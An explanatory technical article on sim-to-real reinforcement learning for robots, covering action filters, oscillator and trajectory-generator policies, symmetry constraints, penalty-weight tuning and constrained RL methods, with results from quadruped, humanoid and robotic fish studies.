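All three filters cut jerk by more than 60%. They barely affected accuracy at the lowest target speed, but errors grew at higher speeds. The Savitzky–Golay filter produced the least jerk, but the rover lost the target at the highest speed, which Orsula and colleagues attribute to the filter's lag. They recommend the simple average as a compromise.

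Filters also weaken exploration, because they smooth out the random noise that training adds to the commands. If the noise is independent at each step, the cart-pole's filter passes only about 13% of it to the motor. The policy may then take longer to discover useful motions. The remaining noise changes slowly, however, and slow changes move a heavy robot further than rapid ones that cancel out. This may partly explain why Cassie learned to jump better with its filter. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) filters only the random noise its planner uses to generate candidate motions, so the underlying command can still change quickly.

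The effect on agility is less clear. Xie and colleagues warn that filters greatly reduce a policy's response to pushes and can harm dynamic motions. In the humanoid comparison by Chen and colleagues, a low-pass filter gave rougher commands and a lower return than smoothness rewards did. Yet with its 4-hertz filter, the real Cassie jumped 1.4 metres forwards, landed on a platform 0.44 metres high and ran 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds. A filter is likely to hinder leaping less than recovery from an unexpected push, which depends much more on a fast response. A leap needs a lot of force but not necessarily a rapidly changing command.

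## Limiting the policy to a family of motions

A *restricted policy class* is a policy form that can produce only some motions, such as smooth cycles below a set frequency. The policy can't produce any other motion, however high the reward for it. A penalty only lowers the score of an unwanted motion, so a large enough simulator error can still make that motion worthwhile.

In the earlier example, policy C gained 4 points from simulator error, and a penalty weight of 0.8 was enough to reject it. If the error added 20 points instead, C would score 24 after the penalty and A would score 8.8, so training would pick C again. If the policy's form excludes C, training can't pick it, however many points the error adds.

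The restriction may also exclude the best motion. Let P be the policy that training picks from the family, Q the family's best policy on the real robot, and R* the highest real return of any policy at all. Because P has the highest simulated return in the family,

R* − R(P) ≤ [R* − R(Q)] + [E_max − E_min]

where E_max and E_min are the largest and smallest simulator errors within the family. The first bracket is what the robot loses because the family leaves out better motions. The second is the most that exploits inside the family can cost. A narrower family never increases the second bracket, but it may increase the first. An error that is the same for every motion in the family costs nothing.

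### Open-loop oscillators

The narrowest families use no sensor readings to choose the motion. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint i the target angle

q_i = a_i sin(θ_i + φ_i) + b_i

Here a_i is the size of the swing, b_i its centre, and φ_i a shift that sets when the joint moves relative to the others. The phase θ_i advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forwards faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two rates. A search algorithm tries sets of values and repeatedly adjusts them towards those that earned the most reward over a whole episode.

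The researchers tested the formula on a cat-sized robot with eight joints and springs between its motors and legs. The formula had fewer than 25 adjustable numbers, and the search considered only frequencies between 0.4 and 2 hertz. For comparison, they trained a neural network with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network received the joints' angles and velocities and set new targets 60 times a second. The reward for both methods depended only on distance covered, with no penalty terms. Both used a simulator that left out the motors' dynamics, with no randomization.

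| Policy | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot | Share of speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

The network had learned high-frequency commands, which made the real robot jerk in place and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators produced the fastest walk on record for that robot. The network was trained without the penalties and randomization that designers would normally use, so the result shows the effect of the policy's form alone, not how the best versions of the two methods compare. The two policies also came from different search algorithms, but the oscillators' commands are smooth because of the sine formula, not the search.

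The oscillators scored far lower than soft actor-critic on two standard simulated tasks, with 2,400 against 10,538 on the two-legged HalfCheetah and 1,235 against 4,514 on Ant. Soft actor-critic's lead may depend partly on motions that real motors couldn't follow, since ordinary policies on such tasks often end up near bang-bang control, where commands switch between their extremes. On Swimmer, a simple rhythmic task, the oscillators scored higher, with 356 against 240.

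Ignoring the sensors protects the oscillators from sensor noise. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, the neural network's performance dropped quickly, while the oscillators' didn't change. The serious drawback is that, without sensor feedback, the robot can't react to a push or recover from a fall.

### Pattern generators with feedback

Vertebrates have circuits in their spinal cords, called *central pattern generators*, that produce the rhythm of walking or swimming while the brain adjusts it. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022), in *CPG-RL*, copied this division of labour for the Unitree A1. Each leg has an oscillator with an amplitude r and a phase θ, and the policy sets their targets 100 times a second:

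r̈ = a [ (a/4)(μ − r) − ṙ ]

θ̇ = ω

The policy chooses μ, the amplitude that r moves towards, and ω, the frequency, which can be at most 4.5 hertz. The constant a sets how fast r follows μ. For a robot walking straight ahead, the foot's position relative to the hip is

x = −d (r − 1) cos θ

z = −h + g sin θ

where d is the maximum step length, h is the height of the body, and g is how high the foot rises when it swings. A third variable turns the step sideways. Software converts the foot positions into joint angles for the PD controllers.

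These equations allow the foot to oscillate faster than 4.5 hertz. The amplitude follows its target like a second-order filter with a natural frequency of about 12 hertz, so a policy that switched μ up and down 20 times a second could shake the foot by roughly an eighth of the maximum step length in either direction. Bellegarda and Ijspeert report no such shaking, perhaps because it earns little reward.

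Their policies worked on the real A1 even without randomization. One used only foot contacts as sensor input. Another made the robot trot at 0.8 metres a second with 13.75 kilograms on its back, more than the robot's own weight, although the added load in training never exceeded 5 kilograms.

The same reward produced unnatural gaits when the policy set joint angles directly. Adding reward terms for torque, joint acceleration, action rate and air time made the gaits more natural but less accurate. When the task included walking sideways and turning, these joint-angle policies worked in a second simulator only if training stopped at the right moment, sometimes within a window of fewer than 50 updates. After that, the return no longer rose but the gait kept getting worse, until the robot took tiny steps with its front legs and held both rear legs in the air. The robot, reward and training settings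 were the same for both kinds of policy, so the exploits came from the joint-angle commands. The comparison used two simulators, and only the oscillator policies ran on the physical robot.

A designer can narrow the family further by coupling the oscillators, so that each leg's phase moves towards a fixed offset from the others. Bellegarda and Ijspeert left out the couplings because these can force a rigid, unnatural rhythm. *Visual CPG-RL* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2022) restored them for a Unitree Go1 that walks around obstacles, and they helped the robot save energy, follow commands and cope with sensor delays of 90 milliseconds.

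### Trajectory generators with a correction term

A *trajectory generator* is a fixed formula that produces a smooth repeating motion whose parameters the policy sets. Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, added a second channel, through which the policy can alter the result directly:

u = u_tg + u_fb

For the Minitaur, u_tg is the generator's target pose for the legs. The policy sets the generator's frequency, stride length and walking height, and adds a correction u_fb for each of the eight motors. Its only inputs are four readings of tilt and rotation, the desired speed, and the generator's current phase.

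The correction lets the policy cancel the generator's output and command any motion, so this design does not strictly limit the policy to a family of motions. The generator is a starting point for training, and Iscen and colleagues report that trained policies usually keep its character and so avoid unrealistic behaviour. Every policy they tried on the real Minitaur at up to 0.4 metres a second worked. At up to 0.8 metres a second, most runs succeeded, though the feet sometimes slipped. With a cruder generator for bounding, the most stable policies largely overrode the prescribed gait and jumped forwards differently. The correction helped there, but it would also let a policy exploit the simulator.

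Part of the benefit comes from the memory the generator provides rather than from restricting the motions. A policy that receives only current readings cannot tell where it is in a cycle, and the generator's phase provides that information. In a test where a point had to trace a distorted figure of eight, an ordinary policy failed. A policy with a clock signal did better, and one with a generator did better still, reaching nearly the best possible score. On the simulated Minitaur, a policy consisting only of a matrix of 77 numbers learned to walk at changing speeds in fewer than 1,000 trials.

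### A robotic fish in a crude simulator

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) used a trajectory generator without a correction term. They had a different purpose, which was to keep the policy within the motions for which they had tested their simulator.

Their robot, built at ETH Zurich, is a soft fish with one motor. The motor turns a pulley, which pulls on two tendons and bends a thin plastic tail. To train a policy in reasonable time, they simulated the water with a fast model that computes force only from how the body is moving at that instant. For a tail that swings by an angle A either way at frequency f, the top speed and the thrust are

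v = A · 2πf

F ∝ v²

A fin swing of 30 degrees at 1 hertz and a flutter of 3 degrees at 10 hertz have the same top speed, so the model calculates the same thrust for both. In real water the thrusts differ because they depend on vortices left by the fin's earlier movements, and the model doesn't include those vortices.

The researchers fitted the model to recordings of the real fish swimming with preset tail movements of 1 to 4 hertz. They used 15 coefficients: five for the head and body, five for the tail, and five for the fin. The fitted angular drag of the fin was about 20 times that of the head, because the coefficients had to compensate for the vortices the model leaves out. A model tuned this way may be adequate for the recorded strokes but badly wrong for others.

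When a policy commanded the motor angle directly, it learned the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because a smaller and faster flutter stays within the limit. Varying the fluid coefficients by 20% during training couldn't reveal the simulator's error either, because every variant had it.

The generator sets the motor angle to

θ_m = θ_c + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

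φ̇ = ω

The policy sets targets for six parameters 50 times a second: the frequency ω, the centre angle θ_c, which steers the fish, and the four coefficients that shape the stroke. Each parameter moves towards its target with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. Training capped ω at 4 hertz, the top of the measured band, so the fish has to make large strokes to swim fast.

Maloney and colleagues describe the flutter as unreachable by construction, but the equations still allow fast motion in two ways. The terms in 2φ repeat at twice the chosen frequency, up to 8 hertz. The centre angle passes only through a first-order lag, so a fast command can still produce a high velocity. The policy's actual motion therefore has to be measured.

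They split the tail's velocity into frequencies and calculated how much of its power was below 4 hertz. They used velocity because it determines the simulated thrust, and because a flutter hardly shows in the tail's angle.

| Motion | Share of velocity power below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Generator policy, simulated | 97% |
| Free policy, simulated | 44% |
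| Free policy with a first-order filter, simulated, swimming forwards | 93% |
| Free policy with a first-order filter, simulated, when the gait reverses | 68% |
| Generator policy, real fish | 62% |

The filter seemed almost as good as the generator when the fish swam forwards, but much of the fast motion returned in the 14 episodes where the gait reversed.

The real fish's share, 62%, is much lower than the 97% in simulation, partly because the researchers mistakenly set the robot's frequency ceiling to 6 hertz instead of 4. The policy outputs a fraction of the ceiling, so every frequency was 1.5 times as high as intended. Correcting for this raises the share to 77%. Irregular sampling of the motor angle also added spurious fast motion, so 62% is a lower bound, but Maloney and colleagues can't account for the rest of the gap.

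#### Results in the pool

The policy ran on the real fish without further training, in an outdoor pool of about 5.5 by 2.7 metres. An overhead camera tracked the fish and its target.

| Test | Runs | Came within 5 cm | Came within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, no disturbance | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| Fixed target, with pushes, a bad start or stirred water | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts from one session don't estimate how often the fish would succeed. The tail beat about 1.3 times a second, far below either ceiling, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the slow stroke. The smooth form of the generator and the slow changes in its parameters probably contributed.

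The fish reached some targets almost directly behind it, although training had covered only targets up to 120 degrees to either side. It missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees, which require a tight turn. It also followed a target moved by hand, but only one of ten attempts at a figure of eight produced two clean loops. Maloney and colleagues attribute these failures to the generator's limited turning. The limited turning may not come from the family of motions itself, because another setting was wrong and made the steering range on the robot 5.3 times smaller than in training.

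#### What the fish study leaves open

The study does not show that the free policy would have failed, because Maloney and colleagues never ran it on the fish. They argue only that its predicted performance is uncertain, since nobody had checked the fluid model at those frequencies. The three simulated policies also trained with different fluid coefficients and motor models, so the percentages don't come from a controlled experiment.

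The deployed policy had trained with an almost ideal simulated motor, and the researchers measured the real one only afterwards. The real motor's position gain was 5.4, compared with 800 in simulation, and it responded about 14 milliseconds late. Given the measured gain, inertia and damping, and ignoring the load of the water, a 10-hertz command would move the tail only about a tenth as far as commanded. A free policy trained in simulation with the measured motor properties might have had little to gain from fluttering, even without a generator.

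Maloney and colleagues conclude more generally that a simulator needs to be accurate only over the motions its controller can produce. The inequality at the start of this section supports this and allows an even weaker condition, because an error shared by the whole family does no harm. This may help explain why the fish swam at all, even though the simulator had no wake, an unrealistic motor and several wrong settings. Feedback also helped, because the policy kept correcting its course towards the target. But the frequency ceiling doesn't prevent other motions outside the range covered by the recordings, such as strokes that are too large or turns that are too sudden.

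### Free and restricted controllers on the same robots

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of controller on a swarm of 20 small, physical wheeled robots. The robots had five missions, such as gathering on a black patch or foraging. Nine methods evolved neural networks to control the wheels. A tenth, Chocolate, could only combine six ready-made behaviours, such as "move towards the light" and "stop", with six conditions for switching between them. All ten methods used the same simulator and produced ten controllers per mission, with 200,000 simulated runs for each controller.

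In simulation, the networks generally did as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine network methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than robots that wandered at random. The real robots often got stuck against each other and the walls, whereas the simulated ones had slid past. Chocolate's performance also fell on the real robots, but by less.

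*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced the family of methods that includes Chocolate. Like regularization, these methods are meant to prevent overfitting, but they limit the controller's form instead of penalizing complexity. Francesca argues in a thesis that too much freedom to represent different behaviours could explain why evolved networks fail on real robots. The swarm results fit this view, but Chocolate's modules also contain human knowledge about useful behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of limiting the controller from the benefit of that knowledge.

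### Built-in symmetry

Most robots have matching left and right sides, and a designer can require the policy to treat them alike. If g is the operation that swaps left and right, the condition is

π(g s) = g π(s)

A symmetry constraint requires the policy to respond to a mirrored state with the mirrored command. This rules out limping and other one-sided movements but not shaking, because two legs that shake as mirror images of each other still satisfy the constraint.

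Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, tested the condition on four-legged robots that stood on their hind legs to push doors open or turn. Ordinary policies learned to keep one foot ahead of the other. Su and colleagues say that imprecise contact modelling made this gait possible in simulation. On the real robots, it failed in both tasks.

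Su and colleagues tried a strict method, which built the symmetry equation into the network's structure, and a looser one, which added a mirrored copy of every training experience to encourage symmetry without enforcing it. On the door task, the strict policy did better, and it opened doors hinged on either side after training on only one. When the robot turned on two legs, the looser policy was more robust and succeeded in nine of ten trials. Their explanation is that a real robot's weight and motors are never perfectly matched, so the best real policy is slightly lopsided and the strict network can't produce it. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) likewise found that a robot with an uneven load and worn motors could climb boxes using policies trained with mirrored data.

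Strict symmetry can also prevent a robot from starting to walk. If the robot stands with its feet side by side, its state is symmetric, so the policy's command must be symmetric too, and neither foot can step first. Su and colleagues avoided this by adding a clock signal that changes when left and right are swapped.

A penalty on asymmetry does not remove all of it. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) compared a penalized humanoid policy with one constrained to be strictly symmetric. The constrained policy had an asymmetry score of exactly zero, while the penalized policy was less symmetric.

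### What a family leaves out

A rhythmic generator may rule out some useful motions. In *Learning Agile Swimming*, Lin, Liu and Wang (2024) worked with a different robotic fish and let the policy command its three joints directly, with only a small penalty on joint speed. Their simulator computed the water flow in three dimensions, and they adjusted it to match the real fish's weight distribution, motor response and communication delay. One second of swimming took two seconds to compute, and training took 11 hours.

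With a target 1.5 metres behind it, the real fish bent sharply and turned around within about a second. It then beat its tail rapidly to gain speed, stopped beating it, and glided to the target, all in five seconds. Its movements closely matched the simulation. No single repeating stroke can produce that sequence. A generator whose parameters change quickly could approximate it, but the lag that keeps the parameters smooth would slow the first bend. On a star-shaped course with sharp corners, the free policy was also faster than three existing controllers while using similar energy.

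The rapid tail beats worked on the real robotic fish, so fast oscillation is not always an exploit. A low limit on frequency, chosen to suit a crude fluid model, might have excluded them. The accurate motor model also mattered, since real performance dropped most when Lin and colleagues left out the adjustment for motor response. Their fish has three motors and sensors in every joint, so its tighter turns can't be credited entirely to the free policy.

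### What the designer must already know

Writing a generator requires knowing roughly what a good solution looks like. For walking and swimming, this includes knowing that the motion repeats, which frequencies are useful, and which limbs move together. Iscen and colleagues chose their generators by intuition and had already optimized the walking generator as a standalone controller. They suggest that future designers could extract generators from recorded demonstrations.

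A small mistake in the formula that defines the family can greatly reduce performance, because training cannot produce a motion outside the family. Raffin and colleagues tested which parts of their oscillator formula mattered by removing them. On Swimmer, the score fell from 356 to −82 when all joints had to move in step, because a swimmer needs a wave to travel along its body. On the one-legged Hopper, the score fell from 1,241 to 986 when the swing and push phases had to run at the same rate, while HalfCheetah did slightly better with a single rate.

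Maloney and colleagues set the fish's frequency ceiling from the range of their own measurements, so they did not need to estimate how fast a good swimmer should beat its tail. They still had to choose frequency as the quantity to limit and a sum of sines as the shape of the stroke.

Designers may not always have to supply the rhythm. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* reports that a network with memory developed its own pattern generator on the Mini Pupper 2, although neither the reward nor the network's structure contained an oscillator. The rhythm continued without confirmation from the sensors, and the network used readings of the body's tilt to adjust it for balance. The rhythm persisted under an extra delay of 320 milliseconds, while that of a network without memory broke down. Unlike a designed generator, this one had no built-in limit on its frequency.

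## Setting the weights, schedules and hard limits

Restricting the policy class requires no penalty weight, but most designers still rely on penalties. A penalty curbs an exploit only if its weight falls within a certain range.

### The break-even weight

Rearranging the earlier condition for a successful penalty gives the weight above which training prefers a realistic motion A to an exploit C:

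w* = (S_C − S_A) / (K_C − K_A)

The *break-even weight* is the exploit's gain in simulated task return, S_C − S_A, divided by its extra penalty, K_C − K_A.

Two of the simulated humanoid policies that Chen and colleagues compared can serve as an example. The policy without smoothing had a return of 28.87 and a command jitter of 42.19, and the policy with smoothness rewards had 26.56 and 5.74:

w* = (28.87 − 26.56) / (42.19 − 5.74) = 2.31 / 36.45 ≈ 0.063 per unit of jitter

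At a lower weight the rough policy would score higher, and at a higher weight the smooth one would. This weight is only illustrative, and nobody trained with it. Chen and colleagues measured jitter after training, and the smooth policy had learned from penalties on other quantities. Real training would also involve many other policies.

Each further gain in smoothness tends to need a higher weight. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, a simulated G1 with only an action-rate penalty had a return of 39.02 and a lower-body action rate of 11.99 radians per second. Stronger smoothness rewards reduced the return to 36.02 and the action rate to 5.92. The break-even weight for this change, which is the loss in return divided by the drop in action rate, is 0.49. The paper's own method, DeCap, reduced the return further to 35.00 and the action rate to 5.02, for a break-even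 weight of 1.13.

### Weights that are too low or too high

Below the break-even weight, the exploit pays. There is also an upper limit, because a robot that stands still incurs almost no cost. If standing still earns S_0 at no cost, walking wins only while

w < (S_A − S_0) / K_A

In the earlier example with three policies, B scored highest once the weight rose above 1. B does less of the task with less effort, like a robot that shuffles. If standing still brings no reward and no penalty, it scores highest at weights above 18. When the break-even weight for an exploit is above the upper limit for walking, no weight on that penalty produces a realistic walk, and the designer needs a different penalty or a better simulator.

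The upper limit on a penalty's weight is much lower early in training. A policy that can't walk yet gains little from moving its legs, but its random movements already incur the full penalty. It can therefore learn to stand still, even at a weight well within the limit for a policy that already walks. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' warning that the bipedal robot Cassie could stand still instead of learning to jump.

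Excessive penalties can also make a robot fall. *ECO* added an energy penalty to ordinary training for BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, and tried weights across three orders of magnitude. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, and high ones made the robot unstable. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a page of advice from the chipmaker's robotics team, describes policies that learn to end episodes early because continuing would bring more penalties than rewards, as happened in one of Singh's simulators. A larger penalty for ending the episode is a quick fix, but its size needs tuning for each task.

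### How extra terms complicate tuning

With several penalties, the realistic motion wins if

Σ w_i [K_i(C) − K_i(A)] > S_C − S_A

Many penalties overlap. Violent shaking raises torque, acceleration and action rate together, so a designer who adds a penalty on one of these can usually lower the penalties on the others. Keeping them all at full strength may make the robot shuffle. Testing every combination of weights is impractical, because three candidate values for each of 14 weights give about 4.8 million combinations, and a single training run can take hours.

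In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) gave a small example of a simulated four-legged robot trained with a reward for speed and a penalty on torque. The robot scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and didn't trot. They corrected these faults one at a time by adding penalties, then repeated the exercise with limits on the same three quantities.

| Step | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
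|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact weight raised to 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Slip weight raised to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slip weight lowered to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gait weight raised to 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Three limits, no added penalties | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Setting the penalties took nine training runs, compared with three for the limits. That ratio depends on the researchers' first guesses, which were often 100 or 10,000 times too low. The interference between penalties is stronger evidence that they are harder to set than limits. When the researchers added the gait penalty, foot slip rose from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second, although they had not changed the slip weight.

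### Why weights need retuning

Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy and its legs twice as long, so holding the same pose takes 16 times the torque. A squared-torque penalty then grows 256-fold. Kim and colleagues divided the torque weight by each robot's mass when training six quadrupeds and one humanoid. They still had to adjust the numerator by hand, from 0.03 for the Mini Cheetah to 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas.

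A conventional reward with 12 terms, tuned for the quadruped Raibo, was reused to train the ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. In simulation, the ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its legs far from their usual pose, because the penalty for leaving that pose was now too weak. A version with three rewards and 11 limits transferred better, although with one form of the speed reward, its tracking error still rose from 0.367 on Raibo to 0.547 on the ANYmal C.

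Changing the control rate affects some reward terms more than others. If a policy sends the same smooth motion at 100 commands a second instead of 50, each change between commands is half as large, so the squared action rate falls to a quarter. The second-order difference falls to a quarter, so its square falls to a sixteenth. Squared torque and the task reward at each step stay about the same. To keep the old balance, the designer would have to multiply the action-rate weight by 4 and the second-order weight by 16, and leave the torque weight unchanged.

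The break-even weight also rises in proportion to the task reward. When Kim and colleagues replaced a quadratic speed reward with an exponential one, they raised its weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03.

### Raising penalties during training

The largest usable penalty weight rises as the robot learns, so many designers start with small penalties and increase them. NVIDIA recommends training on the main task first, adding penalties on torque and action rate once the robot can learn it, and then gradually raising their weights. It considers the action-rate penalty the most important one for transfer to hardware. These are rules of thumb from NVIDIA's own projects, and it gives no measurements to support them.

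The drawback is that exploits earn reward during the early phase. If the policy has already learned one, later penalties may only make it milder, because a realistic motion could require a completely different sequence of movements. Learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps and may not reach that sequence from the exploit.

### Finding a motion first and making it deployable later

A more drastic schedule trains two policies. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, HumanUP, which taught the Unitree G1 to stand up after a fall. Getting up is harder to discover than walking because the robot has to push against the ground with many parts of its body and may have to lower its torso before raising it.

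The first policy finds a way to get up, and the second learns to reproduce that motion under more realistic conditions.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Getting up | Following the first policy's motion, slowed down |
| Starting pose | One lying pose, with some standing poses | 10,000 varied lying poses |
| Body shape for collisions | Simplified | Full |
| Ground | Flat | Flat, rough or sloping |
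| Weight for exceeding torque limits | 0.1 | 5 |
| Weight for torque | 0.0000006 | 0.003 |
| Weight for joint velocity | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Weight for action rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first policy got up in less than a second, which was too violent for the real robot. The researchers stretched the motion to eight seconds, which divides its speeds by 8 and its accelerations by 64, and trained a second policy to track it. With a fourfold stretch, torques and joint speeds were still large, and with a tenfold stretch the second policy failed to learn. Both policies had the same action-rate weight, so the slower target probably accounts for much of the added smoothness.

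In simulation, the second policy got up from its back in 95% of trials with a command jitter of 0.56, compared with 25% and 13.7 for the first. The first policy had practised from only one lying pose, which partly explains its low success rate. A single policy trained from the start with strong penalties, varied poses and the full body shape never learned to get up. He, Dong and colleagues blame the penalties, but the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the poses and body shape.

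On six real surfaces, including a grassy slope and snow, the G1 got up in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's hand-designed controller. Another version of the second policy, trained with the simplified body shape, succeeded in 94% of simulated trials, even when tested with the full shape. It failed all five trials on real flat ground, despite being trained with strong penalties on torque and speed. The researchers suspect that the real contacts differed from those in training.

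### Limits in place of weights

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state a limit in physical units. Training maximizes the expected return J(π) while keeping each cost C_i(π) at or below a limit b_i. A common method gives each limit a *Lagrange multiplier* λ_i and maximizes

J(π) − Σ λ_i [C_i(π) − b_i]

After each round, the software updates the multiplier, where β is a step size:

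λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + β [C_i(π) − b_i])

The multiplier works like a penalty weight. The designer sets a limit, and the software raises the weight while the policy exceeds that limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

The *ECO* method applies this to BRUCE's energy use. Ordinary training had produced a walk that used about 100 joules in 24 seconds, so the designers tested limits between 20 and 100 joules and chose 60, an average of 2.5 watts. Training reached that limit with values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. When the real robot walked at about 0.12 metres a second, its motors used an average of 1.75 watts with ECO, compared with 3.91 under a policy with an energy penalty and 9.12 under a conventional controller.

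The designers still had to search for a workable limit, and they kept 12 ordinary reward terms with fixed weights. Adding three more limits, on self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot height, made the robot fall sooner. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer motions that satisfy many limits at once than a quadruped, because its area of support is small.

An energy limit over 24 seconds also allows short bursts of power. Kim and colleagues handle brief events by limiting how often they happen. In their method, each joint's torque, speed and angle may be outside the allowed range at most 2.5% of the time, averaged over the joints. They use a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier:

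J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(b_i − C_i(π))

The logarithm has little effect when a cost is far below its limit but falls steeply as the cost approaches it, and t sets how sharply this happens. An untrained policy breaks most limits, which would require taking the logarithm of a negative number, so the software starts with looser limits just above the current costs and tightens them as the policy improves.

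In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo robot's joints were outside their allowed angles 0.7% of the time, above their speed limits 0.1% and above their torque limits 0.2%, all well below 2.5%. The robot climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre a second.

### Cutting future reward when a limit is broken

Many simulations already end an episode when the robot falls. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", extended this to limits on torque, joint speed, acceleration, action rate and foot force. Ending an episode at every violation would stop a beginner from learning anything, so their method reduces future reward according to the size of the violation:

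δ = max over i of p_i · min(1, c_i / c_i,max)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it doesn't, c_i,max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the highest probability of termination for limit i. The simulation continues after a violation, but the learning algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.25 for ten steps in a row, later rewards are scaled down to about 6% of their original value.

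Multiplying every task reward by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the method cuts rewards by a proportion. A fixed penalty would become a tenth as strong relative to the rewards. The method needs rewards that are never negative, or a policy could gain by breaking a limit to avoid future losses. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, therefore adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and replaces negative totals with zero.

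Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for collisions and foot force. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit in 0.5% of time steps, compared with 8% for an earlier constrained method, and it earned more reward. When they set p_i to 1 for every limit from the start, the robot learned nothing.

Three versions were tested on a real Solo-12, a light quadruped, with 160 attempts each at crossing stairs, a slope and a platform 24 centimetres high.

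| Version | Successful attempts | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following speed commands | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Limit on deviation from speed commands | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Posture and gait limits on all ground | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first two versions applied posture and gait limits only on flat ground. Enforcing them everywhere made climbing much harder, because a robot has to tilt its body to get onto a platform. A limit can prevent a necessary motion, just as a penalty weight that is too high can. These limits apply only during training, so the finished policy can still break them, although it can't exceed a torque cap in the motor controller.

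### Later constrained methods

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, applied the termination method to Bolt, a two-legged robot with pointed feet and no arms. The policy ran on the real robot without further training, but only after they had modelled joint friction. Without the friction model, Bolt collapsed immediately, despite the limits on torque, speed and foot force.

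DeCap sets separate limits for a G1's upper and lower body. Joint acceleration, for example, may reach 20 radians per second squared in the arms and 600 in the legs. DeCap chose these limits using recordings of an ordinary policy. Future reward starts to shrink at 70% of each limit, so the policy loses reward before it exceeds the limit. When the reduction started at 50% instead, training collapsed and violations increased.

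On the real G1, the upper body's action rate was 0.10 radians per second with DeCap and 0.25 with smoothness rewards, while the lower body's was nearly the same. With DeCap, the robot also carried a 1.2-kilogram load in one hand across five kinds of ground without help, whereas an operator had to intervene with the comparison policy. However, the smoothness rewards treated the whole body alike, and the termination method used in another comparison applied the legs' loose limits to the arms. Separate penalty weights for arms and legs might have achieved part of the improvement.

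In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a model-based controller after the policy, which lets designers add limits even at deployment. They tested this setup on a six-legged robot on snowy slopes and stairs. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the reward weights during learning, based on limits that the designer sets. The aim is to let a quadruped learn safely on real hardware.

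### Can realism impede learning?

Morgenstein and colleagues argue that an accurate simulator can hinder learning for large humanoids, much as excessive penalties do. The joint stiffness a robot needs to hold itself up grows with its mass times its leg length, or roughly the fourth power of its size, while a motor's maximum torque grows only with the cube of its size. If a random target 0.4 radians away requires full torque on a small robot, a target 0.2 radians away requires it on a robot twice as large. Random exploration then keeps driving the motors to their limits instead of producing useful steps. Softer gains make learning easier, but the resulting policy doesn't suit the real robot's controller.

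Researchers trained a first policy for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator with soft gains and no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. Alongside the policy, they trained a network to predict the robot's next joint angles, body positions and foot contacts. A second policy then learned to follow these predictions in a simulator with carefully measured parameters and the real gains, and it ran on Apollo without further training.

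The case study shows that a walk learned with unrealistic motors can carry over to a realistic simulator. The researchers report no policy trained directly in the accurate simulator, so it's unclear whether realism had prevented learning. Even a direct comparison would not have identified the harmful feature, because the simplified version differed in many ways. The researchers also give no success rates for the real robot.

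Other work supports part of the argument. The robot-arm designers left the torque cap out of training because it had made learning worse. But a simpler remedy for exploration that saturates the motors is the command scaling in *BeyondMimic*, which makes a command of a given size correspond to the same share of the motors' maximum torque on large and small robots. Morgenstein and colleagues don't test this option.

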